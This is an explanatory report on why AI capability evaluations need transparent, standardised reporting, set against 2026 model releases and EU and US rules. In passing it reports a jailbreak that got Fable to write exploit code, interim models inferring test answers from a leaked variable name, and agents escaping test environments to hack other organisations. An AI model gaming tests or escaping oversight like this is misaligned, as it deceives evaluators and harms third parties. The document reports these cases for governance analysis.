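# Why Transparent and Standardised Reporting of AI Evaluations Matters for Governance Decisions

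## What is a capability evaluation, and what does a published one contain?

A capability evaluation is a test of what an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do. Some evaluations measure everyday skills such as writing software or answering medical questions. Dangerous capability evaluations measure abilities that could help someone cause severe harm, for instance by making a biological weapon or breaking into computer systems. AI developers run both kinds around a model's release and publish the results in a model report, also called a model card or system card. Governments, customers and researchers use these reports to judge how risky a model is and what safeguards it needs. For the most sensitive tests, these readers rarely see the questions or the model's answers, and instead have a score, a few paragraphs about the test, and the developer's conclusion.

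### From a test question to a claim about risk

OpenAI's TroubleshootingBench is a biology test that measures whether a model can work out why a laboratory experiment failed. This matters for biological weapons risk because written instructions seldom contain everything a person needs in the lab. A novice who could ask a model what went wrong might get past failures that would otherwise have ended the attempt.

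OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes how the company made the test questions. OpenAI asked scientists with PhDs in fields such as virology and genetics to write out procedures they had used in the lab. Anyone who had adapted a procedure from a publication had to change at least several steps, which makes it less likely that the text was in a model's training data. The scientists then added errors, such as a poor technique for homogenising a sample, described the failed result, and wrote three questions on each procedure. After an independent expert review, OpenAI had 52 procedures and 156 questions.

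Someone who sees only the final percentage can't tell what these decisions were or what format the questions took, and the format can differ between two tests of the same name. *LABBench2* (2026), the successor to an older set of biology tests, reports that one of those tests, ProtocolQA, began as multiple choice and that OpenAI made its own version with written answers. The written version is harder, so a reader needs to know which version was used to interpret a "ProtocolQA score".

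Next the tester puts the questions to the model. Elicitation covers everything a tester does to get the model's best performance: the prompts, the tools, extra training, the number of attempts and the amount of computing power. For long tasks it includes a scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions so that it can work through many steps. These choices can greatly affect the result. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which the company's new model tried to break into a widely used web browser, running in OpenAI's Codex software with web access and up to 64 helper agents. The first working attack came after 29 hours, so a tester who stopped after one day would have recorded a failure. That attack was on a build that turned out to lack some of the browser's usual defences, and adapting it to the official release took another 12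 hours.

Testers also choose which version of the model to test. Developers train their public models to refuse dangerous requests, and a refusal in a test can be mistaken for a lack of knowledge. Some testers therefore also test a "helpful-only" version without that training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 includes several biology scores from an earlier helpful-only snapshot because refusals were lowering the scores. OpenAI ran TroubleshootingBench on a version of Astra that does refuse, and corrected for the refusals afterwards.

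Then someone has to mark the answers. Multiple-choice questions need no judgement, but TroubleshootingBench asks for short written replies, so a human expert or an autograder (an AI model that scores another model's answers) must decide which are right. OpenAI's entry for the test in the Astra card does not identify the grader. This omission matters because a change of grader can change a score even when the model stays the same. On SEC-bench Pro, a test of finding flaws in browser software, OpenAI found that the public grading program could not reliably trace a flaw to its cause, which limited how high scores could go, so it used a second AI agent for that part of the marking. Autograders also have biases. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting such tests, cites research in which autograders recognised models from their own family and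 scored them more favourably.

The score calculated from the marks also depends on how refusals are counted. Astra scored 48.44% on TroubleshootingBench, or 63.46% if every refusal counts as a success, which is how OpenAI calculates an upper bound on what the model can do. The gap amounts to about 23 of the 156 questions. (The lower figure does not correspond to a whole number of questions, so it is presumably an average over several runs or includes partial credit. The entry for the test does not include this detail.) SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, excludes refused questions from the count. Astra therefore has three published scores on SecureBio's virology test: 55.78% and 63.11% from OpenAI's two methods, and 57.8% from SecureBio, which tested a pre-release version.

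To judge whether 48% is a good score, OpenAI gave TroubleshootingBench to 12 experts with PhDs and used the 80th percentile of their results, 36.4%, as a human baseline, which is the score of people on the same test. With only twelve people, the 80th percentile is close to the third-best score, so one expert having a bad day could change it. Developers also differ over which human score to use. On the virology test, OpenAI compares its models with roughly the 80th percentile of 36 experts, which it puts at 31%, while Anthropic uses the experts' average of 22.1%. A model that scored 27% would exceed Anthropic's baseline but not OpenAI's, though current models easily exceed both.

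The last step is to turn scores into a statement about risk. Large developers have a safety framework, a published policy on which capabilities call for which safeguards. The framework sets capability thresholds, which are the levels of ability at which further safeguards or review become necessary. Developers tend to describe these levels in words. Anthropic's CB-1 threshold, for example, applies to a model that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to make and use chemical or biological weapons with the potential for catastrophic damage. Test scores don't translate directly into such descriptions, so developers rely on judgement and on "indicative" thresholds for individual tests. Astra's results for the level that OpenAI calls High were as follows.

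| Test | Questions | Astra's score | Score with refusals as successes | OpenAI's indicative threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecureBio virology test | 322 | 55.78% | 63.11% | 31% |
| ProtocolQA, written answers | 108 | 41.36% | 45.37% | 54% |
| Tacit knowledge, multiple choice | 60 | 63.33% | 90.00% | 80% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 156 | 48.44% | 63.46% | 36.4% |

OpenAI counted three of the four tests above their thresholds and decided to treat the model as High as a precaution, adding that laboratory studies might still change the conclusion. The tacit knowledge test is among the three only because of the adjustment for refusals, without which its score falls well short of the threshold. OpenAI also suspects that this test and TroubleshootingBench are at or near saturation, where models score too high for a test to tell them apart. Only a year earlier, every model that OpenAI tried on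 TroubleshootingBench had scored below 36.4%. The decision is still reasonable, because a mistake in this direction means stricter safeguards than necessary. The same four results would be much weaker evidence that a model lacks the ability.

### Other kinds of evaluation

TroubleshootingBench is a benchmark, meaning a fixed set of items with a scoring rule, which a tester can run on many models. In an agent task, the model acts in a computer environment over many steps instead of answering a question. ExploitGym, one of the cybersecurity tests in the Astra card, gives the model known software flaws, and the model succeeds only if it builds a working attack and retrieves a secret string from the target machine. A fixed collection of agent tasks, such as ExploitGym's 869, is also a benchmark.

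Red-teaming is less structured. Experts probe the model however they think will expose a danger, then give their opinion of what they found. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had experts rate the model's help on a scale from 0 to 4. Two of the chemistry experts found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. With panels this small, the results depend a good deal on which experts are chosen.

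A human uplift study compares how well people do a task with and without the model, often assigning them to the two groups at random. It comes closest to measuring what a model adds to what people can already do with tools such as internet search, and the comparison group is essential to that measurement. In a different exercise that Anthropic reports, biologists and specialists in using language models worked together to design a defence against an engineered crop disease. Seven of the nine participants judged that they could not have completed the task without the model, which is useful information but only their own estimate of the model's effect.

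### Who publishes evaluations, and how the model report grew

Developers publish most of what the public sees about a new model. Government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute also test models and issue reports, as do non-profits including SecureBio and METR, a group that evaluates advanced AI. Academic groups and research organisations write many of the benchmarks that the others use. A developer's report can include an outside tester's results. SecureBio's findings on Astra, for example, appear as a section of OpenAI's card, so readers get them through the developer. McCaslin and colleagues see the audience for these reports as governments and other third parties, who need the evidence to avoid both too much caution and too little.

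The form began with a much shorter document, the model card. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018, formally published in 2019), Mitchell and colleagues proposed that developers issue a short standard document with each model. They wanted people choosing a model to compare candidates on fairness as well as accuracy, and they hoped to help policymakers and regulators work out what questions to ask. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) lists nine sections in the proposal, including metrics, evaluation data, training data and ethical considerations. It also lists two worked examples, a smile detector and a detector of toxic comments, each of which did one narrow job. According to *A framework for fostering transparency in shared artificial intelligence models* (2021), a card was to be "a page or two in length", with results for different demographic groups side by side.

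By 2026 that description no longer fit the documents. Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026), in *Model cards...collect ‘em all?*, gathered 22 model and system cards totalling roughly 476,000 words, with the system cards averaging about 30,700 words each. Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.1 runs to more than 200 pages and covers topics ranging from cyberattacks to the model's own welfare. A system card still describes a model, but it now also sets out the developer's case that the release is acceptable. The cards were originally meant to make models easy to compare, but comparison has become harder. Campsie and colleagues found that some cards dealt mainly with capability benchmarks and others with safety tests or deployment decisions, and that they had little head-to-head evidence in common.

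### Test, report and conclusion

The quality of a test, the quality of its reporting and the soundness of the conclusion are separate matters. For example, the Astra card describes a flawed test in which the model received five candidate proteins per task and had to pick out any that would bind to a target. Exactly one always did, but the model was not supposed to know this. When OpenAI analysed the transcripts, it found that some interim versions of the model had inferred it from a variable in the test environment whose name included "single_true". OpenAI disclosed the problem and retired the test. The leak was a flaw in the test, but the reporting was good because it gives readers a reason to discount the result.

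If a developer runs a careful test but publishes only the number, nobody else can distinguish it from a careless one. McCaslin and colleagues deliberately limit their standard to how evaluations are reported. A developer can fully meet it with a badly flawed evaluation, as long as the report contains what an outside expert would need to notice the flaws. A high mark for reporting is therefore not evidence that a model is safe.

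Readers need to be able to check an evaluation's conclusions as well as its results. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 falls short of its CB-2 threshold, the level at which a model could substitute for the rare specialists needed to develop a novel weapon. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination* examines how well the public evidence supports that judgement, including how far the judgement depends on human-intensive evaluations. In November 2026 Anthropic reached the same judgement on the next model, Mythos 5.2. In the system card review *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed but asked for clarity on "what kind of higher number would have triggered the threshold". Until Anthropic specifies that number, outsiders cannot check its judgement against the scores.

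## Which decisions depend on published evaluations?

Developers use evaluation results to choose a model's safeguards, governments to decide whether it may stay on the market, regulators to choose whom to investigate, and buyers to pick a product. A developer has all of its own test records, and a government can ask for them or run its own tests. But most buyers have only what developers and outside testers publish, as does nearly everyone who wants to check whether the other groups decided well.

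### Developers choosing safeguards

A safety framework ties capability thresholds to safeguards, and developers test a model to decide which safeguards it needs. Often the tests don't settle whether the model has reached a threshold, so the decision depends on how the developer handles uncertainty. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with protections called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), which make the model's weights harder to steal and make it harder to get the model's help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 needed these protections. But the model had clearly outperformed Claude Sonnet 3.7, the company's previous release, on key tests, so the company "could not rule out the need" for them and applied them as a precaution.

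Anthropic also judged that Opus 4 did not need anything stricter than ASL-3. Its announcement covers both judgements and allows the company to loosen the protections if further testing puts the model below the threshold. A hint of danger was enough reason to add safeguards, as it was for OpenAI with Astra. But to rule out the need for stricter ones, Anthropic needed tests good enough that a more dangerous model would have shown its ability.

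By June 2026 this judgment had become harder. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share the same underlying model, but Fable has extra safeguards and is for general use, while Mythos went only to a small group of vetted organisations. In the system card, Anthropic treated the model as having reached CB-1 and judged it to be below CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons. It called the latter judgment "a much less clear judgment than for previous models".

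Fable nevertheless passes most biology and chemistry requests to Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), gives a test result as part of the reason. The test used unpublished data from the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics on viruses that carry gene therapies. Models had to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. Anthropic's most capable models beat specialised protein models, although Anthropic had not explicitly trained them for the task. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus, so Anthropic tightened its safeguards even though it thought the model was below the threshold.

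Weaker evaluation results can justify lighter safeguards. Anthropic reported in the Claude Sonnet 5 system card that the model was significantly less capable at cyber tasks than Mythos 5, and gave it safeguards similar to those of the older Opus 4.7 and 4.8.

Evaluation results lead to decisions most directly when one company writes the thresholds, runs the tests and applies the safeguards. That company also benefits from finding that its model is below a threshold, and it decides how hard to test. Readers therefore need to know how hard the company tested to judge how far to trust such a finding.

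### How much a pass tells a reader

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20% of models have a dangerous ability and that harmless models pass a test for it 90% of the time. Among 1,000 models, 200 would be dangerous and 800 harmless, and 720 of the harmless ones would pass. The number of dangerous models that pass depends on elicitation. If good elicitation catches 90% of them, 20 would pass, compared with 100 if poor elicitation catches only 50%. A reader who sees only the test result, and considers good and poor elicitation equally likely, should expect 60 dangerous models to pass.

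The risk that remains after a pass is the share of dangerous models among all the models that pass. If *s* is the share of dangerous models that the test catches, then

risk after a pass = 0.2 × (1 − *s*) ÷ (0.2 × (1 − *s*) + 0.8 × 0.9).

| What the reader knows about the test | Dangerous models that pass | Harmless models that pass | Risk after a pass | Risk after a fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good elicitation | 20 | 720 | 2.7% | 69.2% |
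| Poor elicitation | 100 | 720 | 12.2% | 55.6% |
| Nothing (equal odds of each) | 60 | 720 | 7.7% | 63.6% |

Suppose an official will approve any model with a risk below 5%. If the official knows how the developers tested, the well-tested model is approved and the badly tested one isn't. Without that knowledge, the official puts both at 7.7% and holds both back, delaying a model that should have been approved. An official with a limit of 10% would instead approve both, including the badly tested one, whose risk is 12.2%. Missing information about testing can therefore make officials too cautious or not cautious enough. McCaslin and colleagues hope better reporting will prevent both errors.

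Disclosure doesn't always change the decision. An official with a risk limit of 2% would hold both models back, and one with a limit of 15% would approve both, whatever the developers disclosed about elicitation. Elicitation also matters less when a model fails the test, because the risk is above 50% in every row of the table. OpenAI's decision to treat GPT-6 Astra as High therefore needed less supporting detail than Anthropic's judgement that Mythos 5 is below CB-2.

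A reader could protect against dangerous models by assuming that every unexplained pass came from weak testing and putting the risk at 12.2%. But this would treat a developer that paid for good elicitation and wrote little about it as if it had tested badly, which would give it less reason to pay for good elicitation next time. In practice, the quality of elicitation varies by degrees and the catch rates of real tests are mostly unknown, so a description of the elicitation only helps an expert to estimate them.

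### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released both models on Tuesday 9 June 2026. Three days later the US Commerce Department imposed export controls on them, using rules that restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners. The order came at 5:21 pm that Friday, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It barred all foreign nationals from using the models, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) described the order as the government's most significant step yet to restrict access to the most advanced models. The controls came ten days after President Trump signed an executive order on vetting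 such models before release, in which developers were to take part voluntarily.

Much of the evidence about the models was already public. Anthropic's system card reported that Mythos 5 scored far higher than Opus 4.8 on tests of skills such as writing exploits (working attacks on software flaws), but only modestly higher than Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given to selected partners in April. The dispute that followed was about whether Fable's safeguards kept ordinary users from accessing this ability.

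Anthropic had published the results of attempts to "jailbreak" Fable, or get past its safeguards. In over 1,000 hours of testing, outsiders in a bug bounty, a scheme that rewards people for finding flaws, found no universal jailbreak, which would let someone use the model as if it had no safeguards. An unnamed partner sent Fable single harmful requests using 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and Fable complied with none of them. The UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief initial test. Anthropic concluded overall in the card that breaking the cyber safeguards is "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". The card describes these attacks in about four of its more than 300 pages.

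As far as the public record shows, the Commerce Department acted on other evidence. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order came after the government learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way past Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. On the day of the order, Anthropic said that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. Anthropic was also selective in this statement, which reported that no tester had found a universal jailbreak but omitted the UK institute's progress towards one, which the company had disclosed three days earlier.

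The government explained the order differently. According to a senior official, Anthropic's "recklessness" in addressing vulnerabilities had damaged the government's trust (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). This complaint is about how Anthropic behaved after officials raised their concerns, so no test score could confirm or refute it.

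Amazon's finding was consistent with what Anthropic had published. At launch, Anthropic had warned that jailbreaks would probably be found, and had claimed only that serious ones would be slow and expensive to produce. Both sides could accept that Amazon had found a bypass and still disagree about whether it was serious enough to justify a withdrawal.

Outsiders had little basis for judging this because they couldn't read the Amazon report. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) quotes Katie Moussouris, chief executive of the security company Luta Security, who had read it and thought the government's response "way out of line" with its contents. According to a post on Luta Security's site, its writer seemed to be the only outside expert who had read the report. Moussouris had received it from Anthropic. The public therefore had one outside expert's opinion,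 and one of the parties had chosen that expert.

Anthropic gave a fuller rebuttal on 30 June. It had run its own tests and found that less capable models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the same exploit code. If so, the bypass gave attackers nothing they couldn't already get elsewhere. But Anthropic's account leaves out the prompts, the number of attempts and whether the testers pointed the weaker models towards the right part of the code. These details could change the conclusion, because it is much easier to find a flaw in a short passage someone has already picked out than in a whole codebase.

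The controls ended on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. By then it had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that watches for dangerous requests, to block the technique in the Amazon report. Anthropic put the classifier's success rate at over 99%, which allows for almost one failure in a hundred. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, reported the rate as 99.9%, which would mean one failure in a thousand.

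Anthropic also wrote that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, had tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If this summary of CAISI's view is accurate, test results alone do not explain why the same department had withdrawn the model. Commerce may have had other evidence or a stricter standard than its testers, or it may have acted for reasons unrelated to testing. In a letter to Anthropic, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick credited "significant progress" in the negotiations, which does not show which explanation is correct.

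Customers lost access to both models for nearly three weeks, and the new classifier flags more harmless coding and debugging requests than the old one. CyberScoop expected the classifier to make Fable harder to use for defending computer systems. The withdrawal was too cautious if Anthropic's tests of the weaker models were sound, but it may have been justified if officials knew of something worse than the Amazon report. The public evidence is not enough to decide which.

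Nobody had agreed in advance how bad a jailbreak must be before a government should act, so more test results alone would not have settled the argument. Anthropic made this point and began drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale would score a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easily others could find it. On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's finding would score low on the first measure. Such a scale would at least shift the dispute from recklessness to things that can be measured. But it would be more convincing if the first draft had not come from Anthropic, since the government had just withdrawn its models.

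### The limited release of GPT-5.6

On 26 June, while Fable was still offline, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 for only a small group of companies. Quartz (2026) reported that the White House's cybersecurity and science policy offices had asked for the staggered release because the government wanted to test the model's security first. OpenAI's announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, said that the company had "shared" its partners' participation with the government, but Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved the roughly 20 companies. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also told staff in a memo that the government was approving access customer by customer.

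OpenAI published a system card and a selection of scores with the preview, and promised a larger set of results for the general release. The public therefore had only the smaller set while officials were deciding whether to allow that release. The most important finding for that decision was that Sol, the strongest version, did not reach the Critical level for cyber capability, which is the level above High in OpenAI's framework. In tests on the browsers Chromium and Firefox, Sol found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack, but did not complete a working attack on its own "under the conditions tested".

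OpenAI's announcement does not describe those conditions, which may have mattered a good deal. GPT-6 Astra later needed more than a day to break into a browser build, so a time limit alone can determine the result of such a test. Sol passed, but readers of the announcement couldn't tell whether the remaining risk, in terms of the earlier calculation, was closer to 2.7% or 12.2%.

OpenAI acknowledged that benchmark thresholds cannot capture every way people might use a model, and gave this uncertainty as a reason for releasing it in phases. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an August 2026 article from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, quotes a public post in which Altman wrote that the company had been planning an open launch until the government asked for a limited one. It seems likely that the request decided the matter and that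 the uncertainty about the tests made it easier to accept.

According to Axios, OpenAI said the government supported a wider launch unless the additional testing raised concerns. The administration approved the launch in early July, less than two weeks after the preview began. OpenAI's announcement does not define what would have counted as a concern. Without a definition, outsiders can't tell whether the additional tests found nothing or found something officials were willing to accept.

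### Investigators and buyers

A regulator deciding whom to investigate can compare what a company published with what it did. The Fable 5 system card contains a small example of the kind of mismatch to look for. It described a change to the grading of a test called BenchCAD, but the runs behind the published scores did not yet include that change. Anthropic corrected the description on 25 June and recorded the mistake in the card's list of changes. The mistake was minor, but a reader with only the score could not have noticed it.

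Disclosures can also prompt groups outside government to demand action. The Center for American Progress cited recently disclosed incidents of AI models hacking other systems when it urged Congress to start work on rules for the most advanced models. Companies that disclose more give their critics more to cite, so the number of problems in a company's reports is a poor measure of how dangerous its models are. A regulator that opened investigations based on that number would encourage companies to disclose less.

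Buyers mostly care about whether a model can do their work, and the larger ones test this themselves. Anthropic's launch announcement for Fable 5 quotes several early customers. One found that Fable was the first model to score above 90% on its in-house analytics benchmark. At another, lawyers found in a blind review that Fable's contract edits matched or beat those of their existing model. Such tests are useful because they resemble the buyer's own work, but Anthropic selected the quotations for an advertisement, and disappointed customers don't appear.

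Smaller buyers have to rely more on published scores, and they need to know which version of the model each score belongs to. Fable scores about as well as Mythos 5 when its safeguards are not triggered, and about as well as Opus 4.8 when they are. A biotechnology company that chose Fable because of Mythos's biology scores would often get answers from Opus. The announcement also said that the safeguards were triggered in under 5% of Fable sessions. That figure dates from before the stricter classifier of 30 June, so a programmer who bought access in July could expect more interruptions.

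Test scores matter less when the buyer's main concern is the terms of the contract. The US Department of Defense has tried to designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label for suppliers the government considers a security problem. The Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, traces the dispute to Anthropic trying to negotiate the terms on which it would provide AI for classified systems. OpenAI signed a contract for such work the day after the government acted against Anthropic. Nothing in the think tank's account suggests that test results for either company's model affected the outcome.

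### Do politics and private briefings matter more?

The events of June could suggest that published evaluations hardly matter to governments, because the order followed a report that the public couldn't read and the parties argued about it in private. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision "entirely arbitrary", with no formal testing process or agreed threshold behind it, and said it was hard to tell a safety concern from an attempt to crush a disliked company. Axios' *AI+ Government* described a "shadow AI policy" in which the White House intervenes company by company without clear rules. Adam Conner, who wrote the Center for American Progress article, sees the administration's conflict with Anthropic as a reason for distrust, but accepts that the order may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done something similar.

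Commercial pressure also mattered. Anthropic wanted to release Fable as soon as it safely could, so it accepted overly broad safeguards. OpenAI disliked the government's access process but followed it because it saw this as the best route to a general release.

This view fits the withdrawal order well, because nothing on the public record suggests that Anthropic's system card influenced the Commerce Department. It explains the developers' own decisions less well. Commercial pressure helps to explain why Anthropic wanted to sell such a capable model to everyone, but the test results, not commercial pressure, explain why Fable hands over questions about viruses and not questions about tax.

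Evaluations also mattered in Washington, though mostly unpublished ones. Amazon's report was a test of the model, Anthropic replied with more tests, and CAISI tested the safeguards before the controls ended. Such private evidence has the same weakness as a published score with no explanation. An official who hears that researchers have bypassed a model's safeguards needs to know how much effort it took and whether weaker models can do the same, and a verbal briefing may not cover either. Anthropic claimed within hours of the order that other models could match what Fable had done, but it did not publish enough detail, then or later that month, for anyone to repeat the comparison.

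People who want to hold officials to account need published reports, even if officials who can demand private briefings could perhaps manage without them. Conner wants Congress to attach mandatory disclosure and judicial review to any government power to restrict a model. To judge an order like that of 12 June, the public would need evidence about the model from outside the government's own case, and most of what they could find would be in reports by developers and outside testers.

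Other developers are in a similar position when they prepare their next release. In *The Many Open Questions*, an October article for the legal publication Lawfare, Conner (2026) calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system. The administration had still not released its framework for the most advanced models, and Conner says it was unclear which models the framework covers and who has access to it. A developer that has not seen the framework can't know which test results would satisfy the government or how much detail to provide.

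## What do laws and official commitments require developers to report?

The European Union and California already require developers of the most advanced AI models to report on their testing, and New York will do so from 1 January 2027. Only the EU asks for much detail about how developers test, and most of that detail goes to a regulator. In early December 2026, US federal policy consisted of voluntary arrangements, and the government had not published the main one.

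| Regime | Evaluations covered | Detail about methods | Recipient | Maximum penalty | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Those relevant to large-scale risks | Tasks, scoring, elicitation, human baselines "where applicable", sample outputs | The EU's AI Office; a summary for the public | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | In force, with fines possible since 2 August |
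| California's SB 53 | Assessments of catastrophic risk under the developer's own framework | Summary only | The public; a state office for internal use | $1 million per violation | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | Similar to SB 53 | Probably a summary | The public | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Starts 1 January 2027 |
| Federal testing framework | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | The US government | None; voluntary | Final since August, unpublished |
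| White House Accord | Standards not yet set | Standards not yet set | Outside auditors | None; voluntary | Auditors due by 31 December |

### The EU's Model Report

The AI Act is binding law and places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm that comes with the most advanced capabilities. The main duty, set out in *Article 55* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), is to evaluate these models with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art" and to document adversarial testing. That wording does not specify what a developer should report about a biology test, for example.

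The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is far more specific. Signing it is voluntary, and most of the relevant developers have done so, according to the Commission's page *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Following the Code does not conclusively prove compliance with the Act, and developers that haven't signed must comply with the Act in some other way. The Code's Safety and Security chapter commits signatories to sending a Model Report on each model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. This report is separate from the model cards and system cards that developers publish.

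The Model Report must contain "all results of model evaluations relevant to understanding the systemic risks". Every signatory must assess the risks of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of human control, large-scale cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, and look for others. For each relevant evaluation, the developer must describe the tasks, how it ran and scored them, and how it elicited the model's abilities. It must also compare the scores with human baselines and across model versions and test settings. OpenAI's public documents omit the grader for TroubleshootingBench and the conditions of GPT-5.6's browser tests, both of which a Model Report would have to cover.

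Signatories also attach at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that the AI Office can interpret the results for itself. If one answer in ten has a fault, such as a correct answer that the grader marked wrong, five random samples have only about a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵) of including at least one faulty answer. The AI Office would need 22 samples for a 90% chance. The Code lets it request more, but it would have to suspect a problem or ask routinely.

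The Code also regulates the testing itself, which makes the required descriptions more useful. Signatories must elicit a model's capabilities at least as well as the people likely to misuse it could. They must normally bring in independent outside evaluators, and the Code treats at least 20 business days as an appropriate testing period for most evaluations. The Model Report has to describe the resources that testers had, so it should show when a developer gave them much less time, such as three days.

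Signatories must also list foreseeable conditions under which their case for releasing the model would no longer hold. Mowshowitz has asked what score would put a model over Anthropic's CB-2 threshold, and a good list would give the AI Office at least part of the answer.

### What a signatory can still leave out

A signatory must cover elicitation in the Model Report. Human baselines are easier to omit because the Code requires them only "where applicable" and doesn't define when that is. A developer could argue that no suitable group of experts exists for a new kind of task, and sometimes that will be true.

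The Code does even less to require developers to report statistical uncertainty. Evaluations must have "internal validity", which the Code's glossary defines as results that are as accurate as scientifically possible and free from serious flaws of method. Statistical significance is one item in a list of ways to demonstrate this, which the glossary introduces with "may be shown by, e.g.". A developer could therefore report a score without a margin of error and rely on other items in the list, such as repeated runs or a close inspection of the transcripts. A regulator might not accept this, but the Code does not plainly forbid it.

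The public summary of a Model Report can omit elicitation, uncertainty and baselines. Signatories publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks", and it needs to contain only "high-level descriptions" of the results and safeguards. They may also remove material to protect safeguards or sensitive commercial information. The AI Office could therefore have a detailed account of a test that the public summary describes in one sentence.

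The AI Office may also have to wait for the full Model Report, because a developer acting in good faith can send it up to 15 business days late if it provides an interim version without delay. The interim version must give the developer's reasons for going ahead and any major changes in the risks, but it need not include the evaluation results. A model could therefore be on sale for three weeks before the AI Office sees those results.

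A developer does not need outside evaluators or a public summary for a new model if it shows that the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. One condition is that the new model scores no higher than the old one on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible or harmless differences. If a test understates the new model's ability, the developer could therefore avoid both of the main checks by people outside the company and the regulator. The Code requires a safety margin for measurement error, but this helps only if the developer knows roughly how large the error is.

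Many of the Code's requirements also depend on the phrase "state of the art". The Future Society's policy memo *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* (2026) points out that neither the Act nor the Code settles what makes a practice state of the art. Until someone does, two developers can elicit their models' capabilities quite differently and both claim to comply. Voluntary technical guidance, such as NIST's, may eventually help settle this.

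### Enforcement in the EU

The European Commission's powers over these models took effect on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, require a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw a model. *Article 92* also allows it to evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access that can include source code. Its AI Office could therefore check a developer's description of its elicitation by running the test again with better tools and seeing whether the score rises.

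The European Commission's *Article 101* allows fines of up to 3% of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. According to the copy of the law in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, the Commission can fine a developer that responds to a formal request with "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information". Once the Commission formally asks how many attempts a model had at each task, a developer that leaves the number out risks a fine on this ground.

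The AI Office prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" with developers, and intends to use its formal powers where the dialogues are not enough. It has also opened a channel for whistleblowers, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Employees may be the only people who can tell the office that a Model Report left out an unfavourable result.

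The first formal cases may be about a different problem, AI agents that escaped from test environments over the summer and hacked other organisations. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed the incidents, and the Commission sent both companies requests for information in October. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, citing Bloomberg, that formal investigations could open in December or January. On 6 December the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies.

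Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a copy of the law marked up with July's amendments, shows an exemption for research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The people who spoke to Bloomberg thought the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment. A broad reading of the exemption would leave a gap in the evidence, since developers learn a great deal about a model from tests that go wrong before launch. The Code asks signatories to assess risks throughout a model's life, but it is voluntary and can't extend the Act.

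A shortage of staff may limit the EU AI Office's enforcement more than gaps in its legal powers do. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by Pour Demain that found the office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. A Model Report for one advanced model could run to hundreds of pages, and staff have to read it closely enough to notice omissions.

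### California's SB 53

*California SB 53* (2025) opens with the legislature's finding that not all developers were reporting consistently or sufficiently, and calls for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting". The law's requirements are much looser than this phrase suggests.

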